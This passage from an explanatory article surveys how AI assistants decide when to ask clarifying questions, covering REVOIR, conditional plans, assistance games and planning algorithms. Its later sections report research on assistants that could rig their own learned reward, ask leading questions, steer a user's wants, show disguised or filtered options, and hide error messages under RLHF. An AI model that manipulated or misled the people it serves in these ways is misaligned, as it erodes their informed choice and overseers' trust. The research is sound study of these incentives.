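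3. The model writes five clarifying questions. For each one, it plays a user with each interpretation in turn, which produces 25 simulated replies. After each reply, it updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores that answer.
4. The program subtracts the cost of the messages. If the best question has a higher value than answering now, the assistant asks it.

REVOIR can draft several actions and keep the best, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a single draft for these factual questions to save computation. They use verbal scores for the belief because the probability a language model assigns to a sentence often depends on irrelevant things like typos and length.

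They also define "value of information" differently from Dong and colleagues, as the expected result after the answer, without subtracting the result of acting now. In the pie example, "Is it apple?" would have a value of 8 by their definition and 3 by Dong and colleagues'. Both definitions lead to the same decision, because 8 minus the cost is more than 5 exactly when 3 is more than the cost.

### Acting and waiting for a correction

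Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' main addition concerns what happens after the assistant acts. Earlier work on clarification generally assumed that the conversation ends there. But if the assistant answers "Edmund Gwenn" and the user replies "no, I meant the remake", the answer has revealed as much as a question would have. REVOIR therefore includes the possibility of a second attempt in the value of acting:

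V_act = R_first + P_cor · (R_second − C_cor).

Here R_first is the expected reward of the first attempt, P_cor is the probability that the user corrects it, R_second is the expected reward of the second attempt, and C_cor is the user cost of the correction.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the 1947 film and a 30% chance that they mean the remake. A right answer is worth 10, and asking "Which version?" costs 1. If the user merely wants the actor's name, reading a wrong name and typing a correction also costs about 1. But if the user has asked the assistant to order the film on DVD, a wrong guess means sending back a disc, which might cost 5. The results are:

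| | No correction possible | Cheap correction (1) | Expensive correction (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likelier version | 7 | 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 | 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 |
| Ask first | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The assistant should name Gwenn immediately, but ask before ordering the DVD. In general, if the user always corrects mistakes and the second attempt always succeeds, the assistant should ask first only when its confidence p is below 1 − c/k, where c is the loss from asking and k is the loss from a correction. This is the earlier threshold, 1 − c/R, with k replacing R, the full value of the task. The threshold is 80% for the DVD and zero for the actor's name, so the assistant should never ask about the name, however unsure it is.

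This reasoning depends on the user noticing the mistake. If the user corrected a wrong name only half the time, answering immediately would be worth 7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 9 = 8.35, and asking first would again be better. REVOIR in effect assumes that users correct every wrong guess, because it sets the probability of a correction to one minus the weight of the most likely interpretation.

Real users may be less reliable. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that users can feel better understood after a language model asks clarifying questions, and become more willing to accept an answer that still has problems. So an assistant that asks a question first may get fewer corrections afterwards. Corrections can also be wrong, but according to *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), research on correcting robots normally assumes that the user's guidance is useful.

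The choice between asking and being corrected is older than assistants built on large language models. Aliannejadi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search*, compared search systems that ask for feedback before showing results with systems that ask afterwards. They found that clarifying questions worked better before the results, while suggestions for new queries worked better after them. Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, showed that the best amount of feedback depends on how much it improves the query and on the relative effort it takes. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined a building task in which people who received an ambiguous instruction rarely asked what it referred to and usually went ahead with their best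 guess.

### How well REVOIR did

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which a simulated household robot makes breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk". To estimate the value of a plan, REVOIR prompts a model to write the plan, predict the resulting state of the kitchen, and then judge which preferences that state would satisfy. All the assistants used Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives results for users whose profiles were available as examples or training data ("known") and for others ("new").

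| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, known users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, about 13–15 percentage points more than the fine-tuned assistant, and asked about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before starting to cook while the others could ask as they went along. Its lead over the assistant that always asks seems to come from the examples, because without them the two satisfied about the same share of preferences, although REVOIR asked only a tenth as many questions.

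The low number of questions is also a little puzzling. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for a question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. With a penalty that small, almost any useful question is worth asking, yet REVOIR stopped after about two and scored 7 to 16 points below the assistant that knew the preferences. It may have undervalued a third question because it looked only one question ahead, or it may have rated none of the three candidates it considered each time as useful.

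On ambiguous factual questions, the results depended on the model. With the small Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.495 out of 1 for correctness, and a version of the assistant that was given the right answer to rephrase scored 0.619. REVOIR's best score of 0.553 closed a little under half the gap. ReAct, a common way of running agents in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, did almost as well, scoring 0.541 with 3.8 questions, compared with 0.544 for REVOIR with about 4. REVOIR had a clearer advantage with the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini, where the ReAct agents asked very few questions and gave less accurate answers.

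When the simulated user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. With Llama-3.1-8B and the loosest limits on message length, the total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9. With the strictest limits, the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, although the number of questions fell by about half. The other methods did not replace questions with corrections in this way. ReAct's total rose from 3.8 to 5.1, and the total for an assistant that asked until its uncertainty was low enough rose from 3.9 to 11.9.

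Longer reasoning alone does not seem to be enough for a model to judge when a question is worth asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as an ordinary ReAct agent at five levels of reasoning effort and found that it asked for very few clarifications at any level above "low". Its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently with more effort. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning mainly to write a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. All three are small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

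Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's results also revealed a weakness in the test. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every method that asked questions, because it tended to cover several interpretations at once. For the Santa question, it listed the actors in the 1947, 1959, 1973 and 1994 versions. This can be a good way to avoid asking, since an extra line about the remake does little harm. But the scoring didn't penalise length, so it didn't account for the effort of reading a long list. Covering several interpretations also doesn't work for tasks that require one choice, such as ordering a single DVD.

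### Errors in the belief

Both methods rely on probabilities that a language model generates as text, and these can be wrong. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for medical diagnoses, where a wrong decision has more serious consequences.

A subtler problem is that the model may update its beliefs inconsistently. Suppose the pie robot gives apple a 60% probability and blueberry 40%, and considers asking what colour the user would paint their house. The answer is irrelevant, so the question is worth nothing. But suppose the model becomes more confident in its favourite after any exchange, and gives apple 80% whatever the colour. The calculated result of baking apple then rises from 6 to 8, and the useless question seems to be worth 2. An assistant with this flaw will ask too many questions. This could explain Dong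 and colleagues' losses at high costs, but they didn't test it.

A consistent reasoner can't make this mistake, because the average of its possible future beliefs equals its current belief, a condition called the *martingale property*. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures violations by checking whether a model's current belief predicts which way that belief will change. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models violated the condition in controlled tests. A model's stated beliefs may also be worse than its internal ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in strategic games, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated beliefs in early rounds, and that updating got worse over long interactions.

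In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) measured how much such errors matter. In one test, five models played 20 Questions with no fixed list of animals, and the researchers compared them with an ideal Bayesian player. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right animal was at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal player's, and the weaker models almost never found the animal. Reasoning narrowed the gap substantially for the three models that supported it. The best, Gemma-4-31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a second test, where the models had to classify fictional proteins from measurements, Gemma with reasoning matched the ideal player. When the calculation was too hard to do exactly, Gemini-2.5-Pro made up the results of simulations it hadn't run, but it matched the ideal player once it could write and run code.

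These results suggest that REVOIR could do better with reasoning switched on, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mostly ran it with reasoning off or at a minimum. Filbry and colleagues argue that modern reasoning models may no longer need elaborate procedures for updating beliefs. They would still need a rule about when to ask, since GPT-5.4-mini asked less when it reasoned more.

### Missing goals

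If the user's real goal isn't among the model's hypotheses, no simulated user will express it, and the calculation can't count uncovering it as a benefit of asking a question. In the Santa example, an assistant that considers only the 1947 film won't ask which film the user means. If it considers two films, it will ask, and if the user replies "the 1973 TV version", it can add that to its list. Dong and colleagues' guessing games avoid this problem because the right answer is always on the list.

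The form of the hypotheses mattered a lot in the household tests. In one version, REVOIR kept six complete profiles of the user. In another, it kept 16 separate preferences, such as "drinks coffee with milk", each with its own probability. Six profiles cover only six combinations of preferences, while 16 yes-or-no preferences cover 65,536. Without examples, the version with complete profiles satisfied 33–36% of preferences, no better than ReAct, and the version with separate preferences satisfied 49–52%. Complete profiles can work if the model is given examples of real ones, which raised that version's result to 48–50%.

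### Invented utilities and users

In the guessing games, the researchers set the value of guessing a diagnosis at ten times that of guessing an animal. REVOIR usually has no such numbers, so it prompts a model to score its own drafts. For factual questions, the score measures whether a draft addresses the user's presumed intent, but the model has no reference answer to check the draft against. A confident falsehood can therefore score well, and asking the user a question may then appear to add little. The benchmark's separate judge does have the reference answer, but even its rankings matched people's in only 41 of the 57 comparisons where people preferred one answer.

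The simulated replies may also differ from what the user would say. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who answered a fifth of the assistant's questions with unhelpful replies like "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's user model didn't account for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when it had only one attempt. When the user could correct it, it was the most accurate with Llama-3.1-70B and within 0.004 of the best method with Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern held when they raised the share of unhelpful replies as high as 90%, while the ReAct agents became visibly less accurate.

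In their small comparison with real people, participants read 89 conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user would probably have accepted these wrong answers without correcting them, so the experiments may overstate how safely an assistant can act first and wait for a correction.

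### Computing cost

Simulating so many conversations takes a lot of computation. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per factual question, compared with 2,600 for ReAct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave this out of the calculation because they assume that computation matters little compared with the user's time. Using even more tokens on ordinary sampling can also help. When ReAct generated 20 candidate responses at each step, voted on whether to ask and then picked the best candidate, it scored 0.564, slightly above REVOIR's best of 0.553, but used about 74,000 tokens.

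## Plans that depend on answers not yet given

The methods so far assume that the user is available to reply. Often the user is in a meeting, asleep or on a plane. The assistant then has to decide what to do before it can ask, and its choice affects how useful the answer will be.

A **conditional plan**, whose later steps depend on feedback still to come, has the form of a tree. The trunk is a sequence of actions. An ordinary recipe has only a trunk, but a conditional plan splits where feedback arrives, with one branch for each thing the assistant might observe, such as each possible answer. A branch can contain more actions and questions, and can split again.

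The expected value of a conditional plan p under the belief b is

V(p, b) = r(b, a) + Σ_y P(y | b, a) · V(p_y, b_y).

Here a is the plan's first action and r(b, a) is its expected reward, which is negative if the action is a question. The sum runs over every observation y the assistant might make next, where p_y is the branch that follows y and b_y is the updated belief. The earlier formula for the value of a single question covers the simplest tree, in which the question comes first and each branch has one action. In a longer tree, the assistant can do useful work before it asks, but it has to choose that work without knowing which branch it will follow.

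### A pie with a deadline

On TalkRL, Rohin Shah gave the standard example, from his 2020 paper with colleagues. Alice has asked a robot to bake a pie, but she is at the office and the robot can't reach her. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess is not very likely to be right. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes that first, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and adds it.

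We can calculate how much this plan is worth using the earlier pie numbers. The probabilities are 0.5 for apple, 0.3 for blueberry and 0.2 for cherry, the right pie is worth 10, and asking a question subtracts 1. Suppose it is now 5 o'clock, Alice returns at 6 and dinner is at 7. Making the crust takes an hour, baking takes another, and each hour of lateness subtracts 2.

| Plan | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | Expected result |
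|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess now | Make crust | Bake apple pie | | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Wait, then ask | Nothing | Make crust | Bake Alice's choice | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |
| Crust first, then ask | Make crust | Bake Alice's choice | | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The first and third plans are identical until 6 o'clock. A robot that chooses apple at 5 gains nothing by choosing early, because it can't use the apples until 6.

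Now suppose a cherry pie needs a different crust. If the robot makes the ordinary crust and Alice asks for cherry, the robot has to start again and dinner is an hour late. This happens 20% of the time, so the expected result falls by 0.2 × 2, from 9 to 8.6. Making the crust first is still much better than waiting.

The plan also works well when the penalty for lateness is larger. Waiting idly is worse than guessing once the penalty for an hour's delay exceeds 4. Making the crust first always averages at least 7, even when cherry needs its special crust, because the robot can give up on cherry and serve the wrong pie on time. It then gets 10 in the 80% of cases where Alice wants apple or blueberry and 0 in the rest, minus 1 in every case for the question.

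### Which steps to take early

A step that every likely answer requires is the safest to take before asking, but a step that suits only one answer can also be worth taking early if little is lost by undoing it. Suppose each filling needs its own crust and the robot makes the one for apple. Half the time it has to start again, so the expected result is 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 8, which still beats waiting. If throwing away a crust also wastes ingredients worth w, the result is 8 − 0.5w, and waiting is better when w is more than 2. Similarly, an assistant can hold a seat on a flight before it knows the traveller's preferences, since it can release the seat, but it should be slower to buy a non-refundable ticket.

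Sometimes the best early step is one that would be second-best if no answer were coming. Suppose the robot can make a cinnamon crust, which suits only apple and raises the value of an apple pie to 10.5. A robot that will never hear from Alice should use it, because its expected result is then 5.25 instead of 5. If Alice will be home at 6, the comparison changes:

- With the plain crust, the robot can bake any pie on time, for a result of 9.
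- With the cinnamon crust, it gets 10.5 if she wants apple. Otherwise, it has to make a plain crust and serve dinner an hour late, for 8. The average is 9.25, or 8.25 after subtracting the cost of the question.

The plain crust is worth 0.75 more because it keeps the other two pies available. This follows from calculating the value of the whole tree, including the branches where Alice doesn't want apple, so no separate rule about keeping options open is needed.

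### Why a reward learner can't make this plan

In a reward learner, one module has to finish learning before the other can start to act. If the learning module stops at 5 o'clock, before Alice is home, the robot has to guess and gets a reward of 5. If it continues until Alice can answer, the robot stands idle for an hour and gets a reward of 7. The plan with a reward of 9 requires the robot to act before it asks a question, which this design doesn't allow.

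Giving the second module a full set of probabilities instead of a single best guess doesn't help. Its input would show that apple has only a 50% chance, but it would have no way to find out more, so it would still bake apple. The input also needs to include the fact that the probabilities will change at 6, and what the module could do then.

A much larger scheme follows the same order. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a naive early strategy for aligning AI with human values. Researchers would infer a reward function from a huge database of human behaviour, then train an AI to maximise it. Such an AI could start with very good information about people and still be unable to plan around what it would later learn from them.

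Shah and colleagues also considered a compromise called interactive reward learning, in which the two modules alternate. The system might spend ten steps learning, then ten acting, and repeat. Shah told TalkRL that they more or less made this design up because people often suggested it as a fix, and that it doesn't work since the two modules don't communicate.

Suppose the cinnamon crust is available, the acting module works from 5 to 6, the learning module asks Alice at 6, and the acting module then continues. At 5, the acting module plans as if its current probabilities were final, so it chooses the cinnamon crust, because 5.25 is more than 5. The expected result is then 8.25 instead of 9. If only the plain crust were available, the same schedule would yield 9, but only by luck. If the acting module worked for two hours at a time, the robot would bake the apple pie without asking Alice,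 even though she was in the kitchen.

The learning module has the opposite problem, because it lacks information about what the acting module is likely to do and so may ask irrelevant questions, such as one about house paint. A designer could fix both problems by giving each module information about what the other might do next. But the two modules would then together be an assistant in Shah's sense, however the code was organized, because the acting module would plan around possible answers and the learning module would choose questions for their effect on the plan.

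Lindner and colleagues made half of this fix by choosing questions that help find a good policy. Their method still learns first and acts afterwards, so it would ask Alice a better question but wouldn't start the crust before she answered. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) describes an assistant that makes proposals to a person who stays in charge of the task. Its planning links inference about the person's preferences with control, and the paper identifies this link as the difference from active reward learning.

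### When the two designs are equivalent

Shah and colleagues use the term *two-phase communicative assistance* for the form of assistance that is equivalent to reward learning. Shah told TalkRL that, roughly, "two-phase" means all the communication comes before all the acting, and "communicative" means the first phase serves only to exchange information.

The designs match because each can be translated into the other. A reward learner becomes a two-phase assistant if one treats its questions as the assistant's actions in the first phase, its reward estimate as the assistant's belief, and the second module's behaviour as the assistant's policy in the second phase. In the other direction, a two-phase assistant learns nothing more about the goal once it stops communicating. The best it can do from then on is to maximise expected reward under the belief it already has, which a separate module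 could do equally well.

Reward learning is therefore a special case of assistance, and an ideal assistant never does worse than an ideal reward learner on the same task. The two do equally well if the user can answer everything at the start and the work reveals nothing new about the goal. For example, someone who orders a pie while standing next to the robot doesn't need one that can plan around later answers. The assistant has an advantage when answers come late or when questions arise from the work itself, but the combined design requires much more computing.

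### Could the assistant steer the answer?

Combining learning and acting also creates a risk, because an assistant whose success depends on what it learns about the user may be able to do better by influencing what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. They point out that the person's feedback then becomes something the agent can optimise.

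In the main example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal a parent recommends. The banker's goal is easier to achieve, so the child would score 10 with it and only 1 with the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can score 10 by asking the mother. They call this process *riggable*, because the agent's actions can shift the reward function it expects to end up with.

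An agent in this position may even do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 2 points and asking the father loses it none. Losing 2 points is bad under both the banker's goal and the doctor's goal, but the child will still ask the mother, because it then scores 8 instead of 1.

Requiring that the agent's actions leave the probability of each goal unchanged isn't enough to prevent this, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it wants the other side to win. Either way, "white wins" and "black wins" each have a 50% chance of becoming its goal. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

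Their stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not control. The child's situation meets this condition if the parents always agree. Asking either parent then reveals the right career, and the child can't change the answer by choosing whom to ask.

### The reply from a fixed goal

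Assistance games are designed to meet this condition. The assistant cannot alter the goal θ, and the reward depends on θ itself rather than on the assistant's estimate of it, so an assistant that misleads itself about θ will only choose worse actions.

Suppose the robot could ask Alice a leading question, "You'd be happy with apple, wouldn't you?", and she would say yes whichever pie she wanted. A robot that adopted her reply as its goal would expect to score 9 (10 for the apple pie minus 1 for the question). In an assistance game, a robot with an accurate user model would predict that she'd say yes either way, so her answer would leave its belief in apple at 50%. It would expect to score 4 by asking and 5 by guessing, so it has no reason to ask.

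This argument requires the assistant to use the same user model to predict answers and to interpret them. Assistants built on language models may not do so, especially if, like Dong and colleagues' assistant, they don't update by Bayes' rule. Suppose Alice always says yes to the leading question if she wants apple, and says yes 80% of the time if she doesn't, so the overall chance of a yes is 90%. By Bayes' rule, a yes should raise the probability of apple only from 50% to 56%, and the question is worth 0.6, too little to justify asking it. But if the model predicts the 90% correctly and then takes a yes at face value, raising the probability of apple to 95%, the leading question appears to be worth 4.15, while the neutral question "Is it apple?" is worth 3. The assistant would therefore prefer the leading question without any intention to manipulate her.

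The goal itself may also change. If the smell of baking apples would make Alice want apple pie, and the robot's reward depends on what she wants at 7, it has a reason to fill the house with that smell before she gets home. A designer could define the goal as whatever she wanted when she left for work, but then the robot would have to ignore a genuine change of mind.

### Interfering with what the user sees

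Even with a fixed goal, an assistant may gain from controlling what information a person gets. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask when an assistant that fully shares a person's goal would hide something from them, in games where each sees only part of the situation.

An assistant often has good reason to give the user more information. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the user should do nothing. With a log, the user can follow a conditional plan and run the experiment only if the installation worked,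 which has an expected value of 0.5, so the best assistant switches logging on.

Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, can encourage the system to hide error messages to get better ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues say that a key advantage of assistance games over RLHF is that they remove such incentives for deception. Emmons and colleagues support part of this claim by proving that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the user responds in the best possible way.

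They also found three reasons why a well-meaning assistant might interfere:

- **To pass on what it knows.** A user is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, its best option is to hide the incompatible ones. A user who knows that it filters the list this way learns more from the short list than from the full one.
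- **To find out what the user wants.** A user has to choose between two machines that are both built around ordinary processors (CPUs). The user cares a little about the brand of processor and a lot about whether a machine has graphics processors (GPUs). An honest list would reveal only the preferred brand. If the assistant makes one machine look like a GPU machine, the user's choice reveals the preference that matters for later jobs.
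- **To make a decision easier.** A user is choosing between two settings, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact value, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. In their model, the user averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

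The case of the disguised machine bears most directly on clarifying questions, because the assistant uses the false list to learn something it could have asked. Emmons and colleagues prove that the incentive disappears if the user and the assistant can send each other messages freely. But they note that messages take time and effort, and that asking before every decision would be cumbersome. Suppose answering a question is a loss of 1 to the user, while the disguise is an average loss of only 0.5 because the user may end up with the less-liked brand. An assistant that counts only these losses will prefer the disguise. To prevent this, a designer has to forbid false lists or count being misled as a loss in itself. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

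In their simulation, a person chooses among five products after the assistant has hidden some of them. Each product's value is the sum of a part the person can see and a part only the assistant may know. When the assistant knew nothing extra, hiding products always made the result worse. The more it knew, the stronger its incentive to hide them. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many as it could, which in effect meant choosing for the person. These results come from a mathematical model of human error, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

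### When no answer comes

A conditional plan also needs a branch for silence. Suppose Alice may be held up at work, in which case she will send a friend to collect the pie at 7 and the robot will never hear which filling she wanted. If q is the probability that she comes home at 6, and the robot uses apple whenever she doesn't, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Alice comes home | Alice is held up | Better than guessing if |
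|---|---|---|---|
| Guess now | 5 | 5 | |
| Wait, then ask | 7 | 3 | q is above 50% |
| Plain crust first, then ask | 9 | 5 | q is above 0 |

The robot loses nothing by making the crust first, even if the answer never comes, because at 6 it can still act on the guess it would have made without asking. But if its plan doesn't include what to do without an answer, it will still be waiting with an unfilled crust when the friend arrives.

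Keeping options open is less clearly right when doing so lowers the payoff if no answer comes. The plain crust, which keeps options open, yields 9 if Alice comes home and 5 if she doesn't, while the cinnamon crust yields 8.25 and 5.25. The plain crust is better only if q, the probability that she comes home, is above 25%. An assistant that expects replies from someone who seldom gives them will keep accepting lower payoffs to preserve options it rarely uses.

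### When the user model is wrong

Even when the goal is fixed, an assistant can misread the evidence and serve the user badly. The assistance game assumes that the person knows θ, but people often find out what they like by trying things. If Alice has chosen a different pie each week because she is still exploring, her choice of cherry last week is weak evidence of what she wants today.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) examines this problem with a game like a row of slot machines. The player doesn't know which machine pays best and learns by playing. The assistant sees which machines the player picks but not how much they pay. The researchers trained assistants for several kinds of player and measured regret over 100,000 games. When the assistant had the correct model of how the player learned, it reduced regret for most kinds of player. When it assumed the player already knew the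 best machine and only made occasional mistakes, regret could be higher than with no assistant.

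## How such plans are computed

The best plan for the pie was easy to find because it contained only one question with three possible answers. Longer plans are much harder to find. Suppose an assistant can ask five questions, each with three possible answers. A complete plan then ends in 3^5 = 243 branches and includes a choice of question at 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 points. If there are ten questions to choose from at each point, there are 10^121 possible plans.

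A program can avoid comparing whole plans by working backwards. It finds the best final action for every situation, then the best last question, then the best question before that, until it reaches the first. But a situation includes the assistant's belief, which usually differs from one sequence of questions and answers to another. With ten possible questions and three answers to each, there are 30^5 (about 24 million) sequences of five questions and answers, and 30^10 (about 590 trillion) sequences of ten.

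Value iteration, an exact method for POMDPs, saves some of this work. It calculates each plan's result under every goal. A plan's value for any belief is then a weighted average of those results, so the program can discard the plans that aren't best for any belief. In the worst case, though, too many plans remain. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that POMDPs with a limited number of steps are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In 2003, Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that without such a limit, no algorithm can solve every case.

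### Solving small games exactly

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made exact solutions practical for small assistance games. In the paper's example, a person and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich or soup but can't tell the robot which. At each step, each adds one ingredient or nothing, and both score 1 if they make the right meal.

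In the 2016 version of the problem, an imaginary coordinator chooses both players' policies. At each step, it must give the person an instruction that covers every possible goal, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The number of possible instructions grows exponentially with the number of goals. With two ingredients, the person has three options at each step, so six recipes allow 3^6 = 729 instructions. The robot also has three options, which makes 2,187 combinations per step.

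Malik and colleagues noticed that most of these instructions are unnecessary because the person knows the recipe. Once the program has fixed how the robot would respond to each ingredient, it can calculate what the person should do under each recipe, so it only has to choose among the robot's three options. The solution is still optimal. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, but the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. The method also works for people who make mistakes, if the designer can specify how their chance of choosing each action depends on how well it would turn out.

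In the solutions, the person teaches the robot. Someone who wants soup adds tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. Someone who wants a sandwich adds nothing for a turn, because any ingredient might look like the start of a soup. A robot that expected this behaviour always made the right meal, while one that assumed the person acted as if alone failed up to half the time. But this success depends on the person actually teaching. In simulations with four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when the person taught. When the person acted as if alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if the person also made mistakes.

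### Assuming the goal will soon be known

QMDP, a method that needs less computation, assumes that the assistant will learn the goal right after its next action, whatever that action is. For each action, the program calculates the best result the action could lead to under each goal, then averages these results, weighting each by the goal's probability in the current belief. This requires solving one ordinary planning problem per goal, with no branching over beliefs.

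In the pie example, QMDP makes a good choice at 5 o'clock. The robot makes the plain crust, which scores 10 under every goal, while the cinnamon crust averages 9.25. But at 6, when Alice is home, it should ask her which filling she wants, and it doesn't. It calculates a score of 9 for asking, because the question subtracts 1, and 9.97 for doing nothing for a minute, because it expects to know the answer by then and lose only the minute. A minute later it makes the same calculation and keeps waiting. An assistant that uses QMDP can therefore choose actions that leave several goals achievable, but it has no reason to ask a question that lowers its score.

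*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) illustrates the benefit of QMDP in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. When the quickest route to the likeliest goal would have put another goal out of reach, QMDP kept both reachable. It was safer than an assistant that pursued a single goal picked at random, with likelier goals picked more often. But in a puzzle where the inferred goals were inaccurate, QMDP failed, while the other assistant sometimes helped.

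### Searching over possible users

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the branching but explores only a small part of the tree. It simulates the task thousands of times, mostly trying the actions that have done well so far, and averages the results. Malik and colleagues adapted this method too. With four recipes and four ingredients, their version scored an average of 0.63 out of 1 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for the standard version.

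De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, used tree search to help users whose goals and biases are both unknown. Their assistant only gives advice, of the form "have you considered this?", and the user decides whether to take it. The assistant plans its advice as follows:

1. It draws a possible user from its belief, with a particular goal and a particular bias.
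2. It simulates a sequence of suggestions and this user's reactions to them.
3. It scores the outcome by this user's own goal and updates the average result of each suggestion it tried.
4. It repeats this with many other possible users, and then makes the suggestion with the best average.

Since users react differently to the same suggestion, the simulations also show which suggestions would reveal the most useful information about the user. The assistant can therefore learn about the user by making a suggestion instead of asking a question.

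In one test, simulated users planned a day trip by choosing from 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias, which meant they refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that ignores this bias may conclude that a user who rejects a distant museum dislikes museums. From the 18th interaction on, users with the advising assistant had significantly better trips than users with any of the alternatives, such as an assistant that asked them to compare trips and then planned the rest itself. When the assistant could also change the trip directly, it was ahead from the eighth interaction. Versions that assumed everyone or nobody had the bias did significantly worse than the one that inferred it.

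In another test, users managed a shop's stock, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand. They scored 124 on average without help and 186 with advice. The best alternative, which watched the user for ten steps and then took over, scored 166. A program that knew the user's goal from the start scored 188.

All these users were simulated, and they followed the same model of decision-making that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski say they didn't test what happens when this model is wrong, which is likely with real people. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it isn't always possible to identify both a person's goal and their biases from behaviour. *More Than Irrational* (2025) studies a related problem, in which users have biased beliefs and the assistant decides whether to step in and what to suggest, such as a reminder of something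 the user saw earlier.

Searching over conversations is harder because a question or reply can be phrased in endless ways. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say existing solvers for POMDPs and assistance games can't handle goals and messages in ordinary language, which is why REVOIR looks only one question ahead. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) plans over several turns by keeping the goals simple. Its assistant has a list of candidates, such as the items a user might be looking for, and evaluates each possible move by its long-term effect on uncertainty about those candidates. It then puts the chosen move into words.

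### AssistanceZero

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* complained that inference in assistance games becomes impractical as environments get bigger and tasks get longer. AssistanceZero, the method Laidlaw and colleagues used to train their Minecraft assistant, is the strongest evidence that this problem can be overcome, at least in a game.

The game takes place in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and a player or assistant can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. That makes more than 20,000 actions, most of which are impossible at any given moment. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. The assistant can't ask questions in words and the player can't send it messages, so it learns about the house only by watching the player build and correct its mistakes. If the assistant places a wrong block and the player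 removes it, the lost point comes back, so the reward reflects the delay but not the player's effort.

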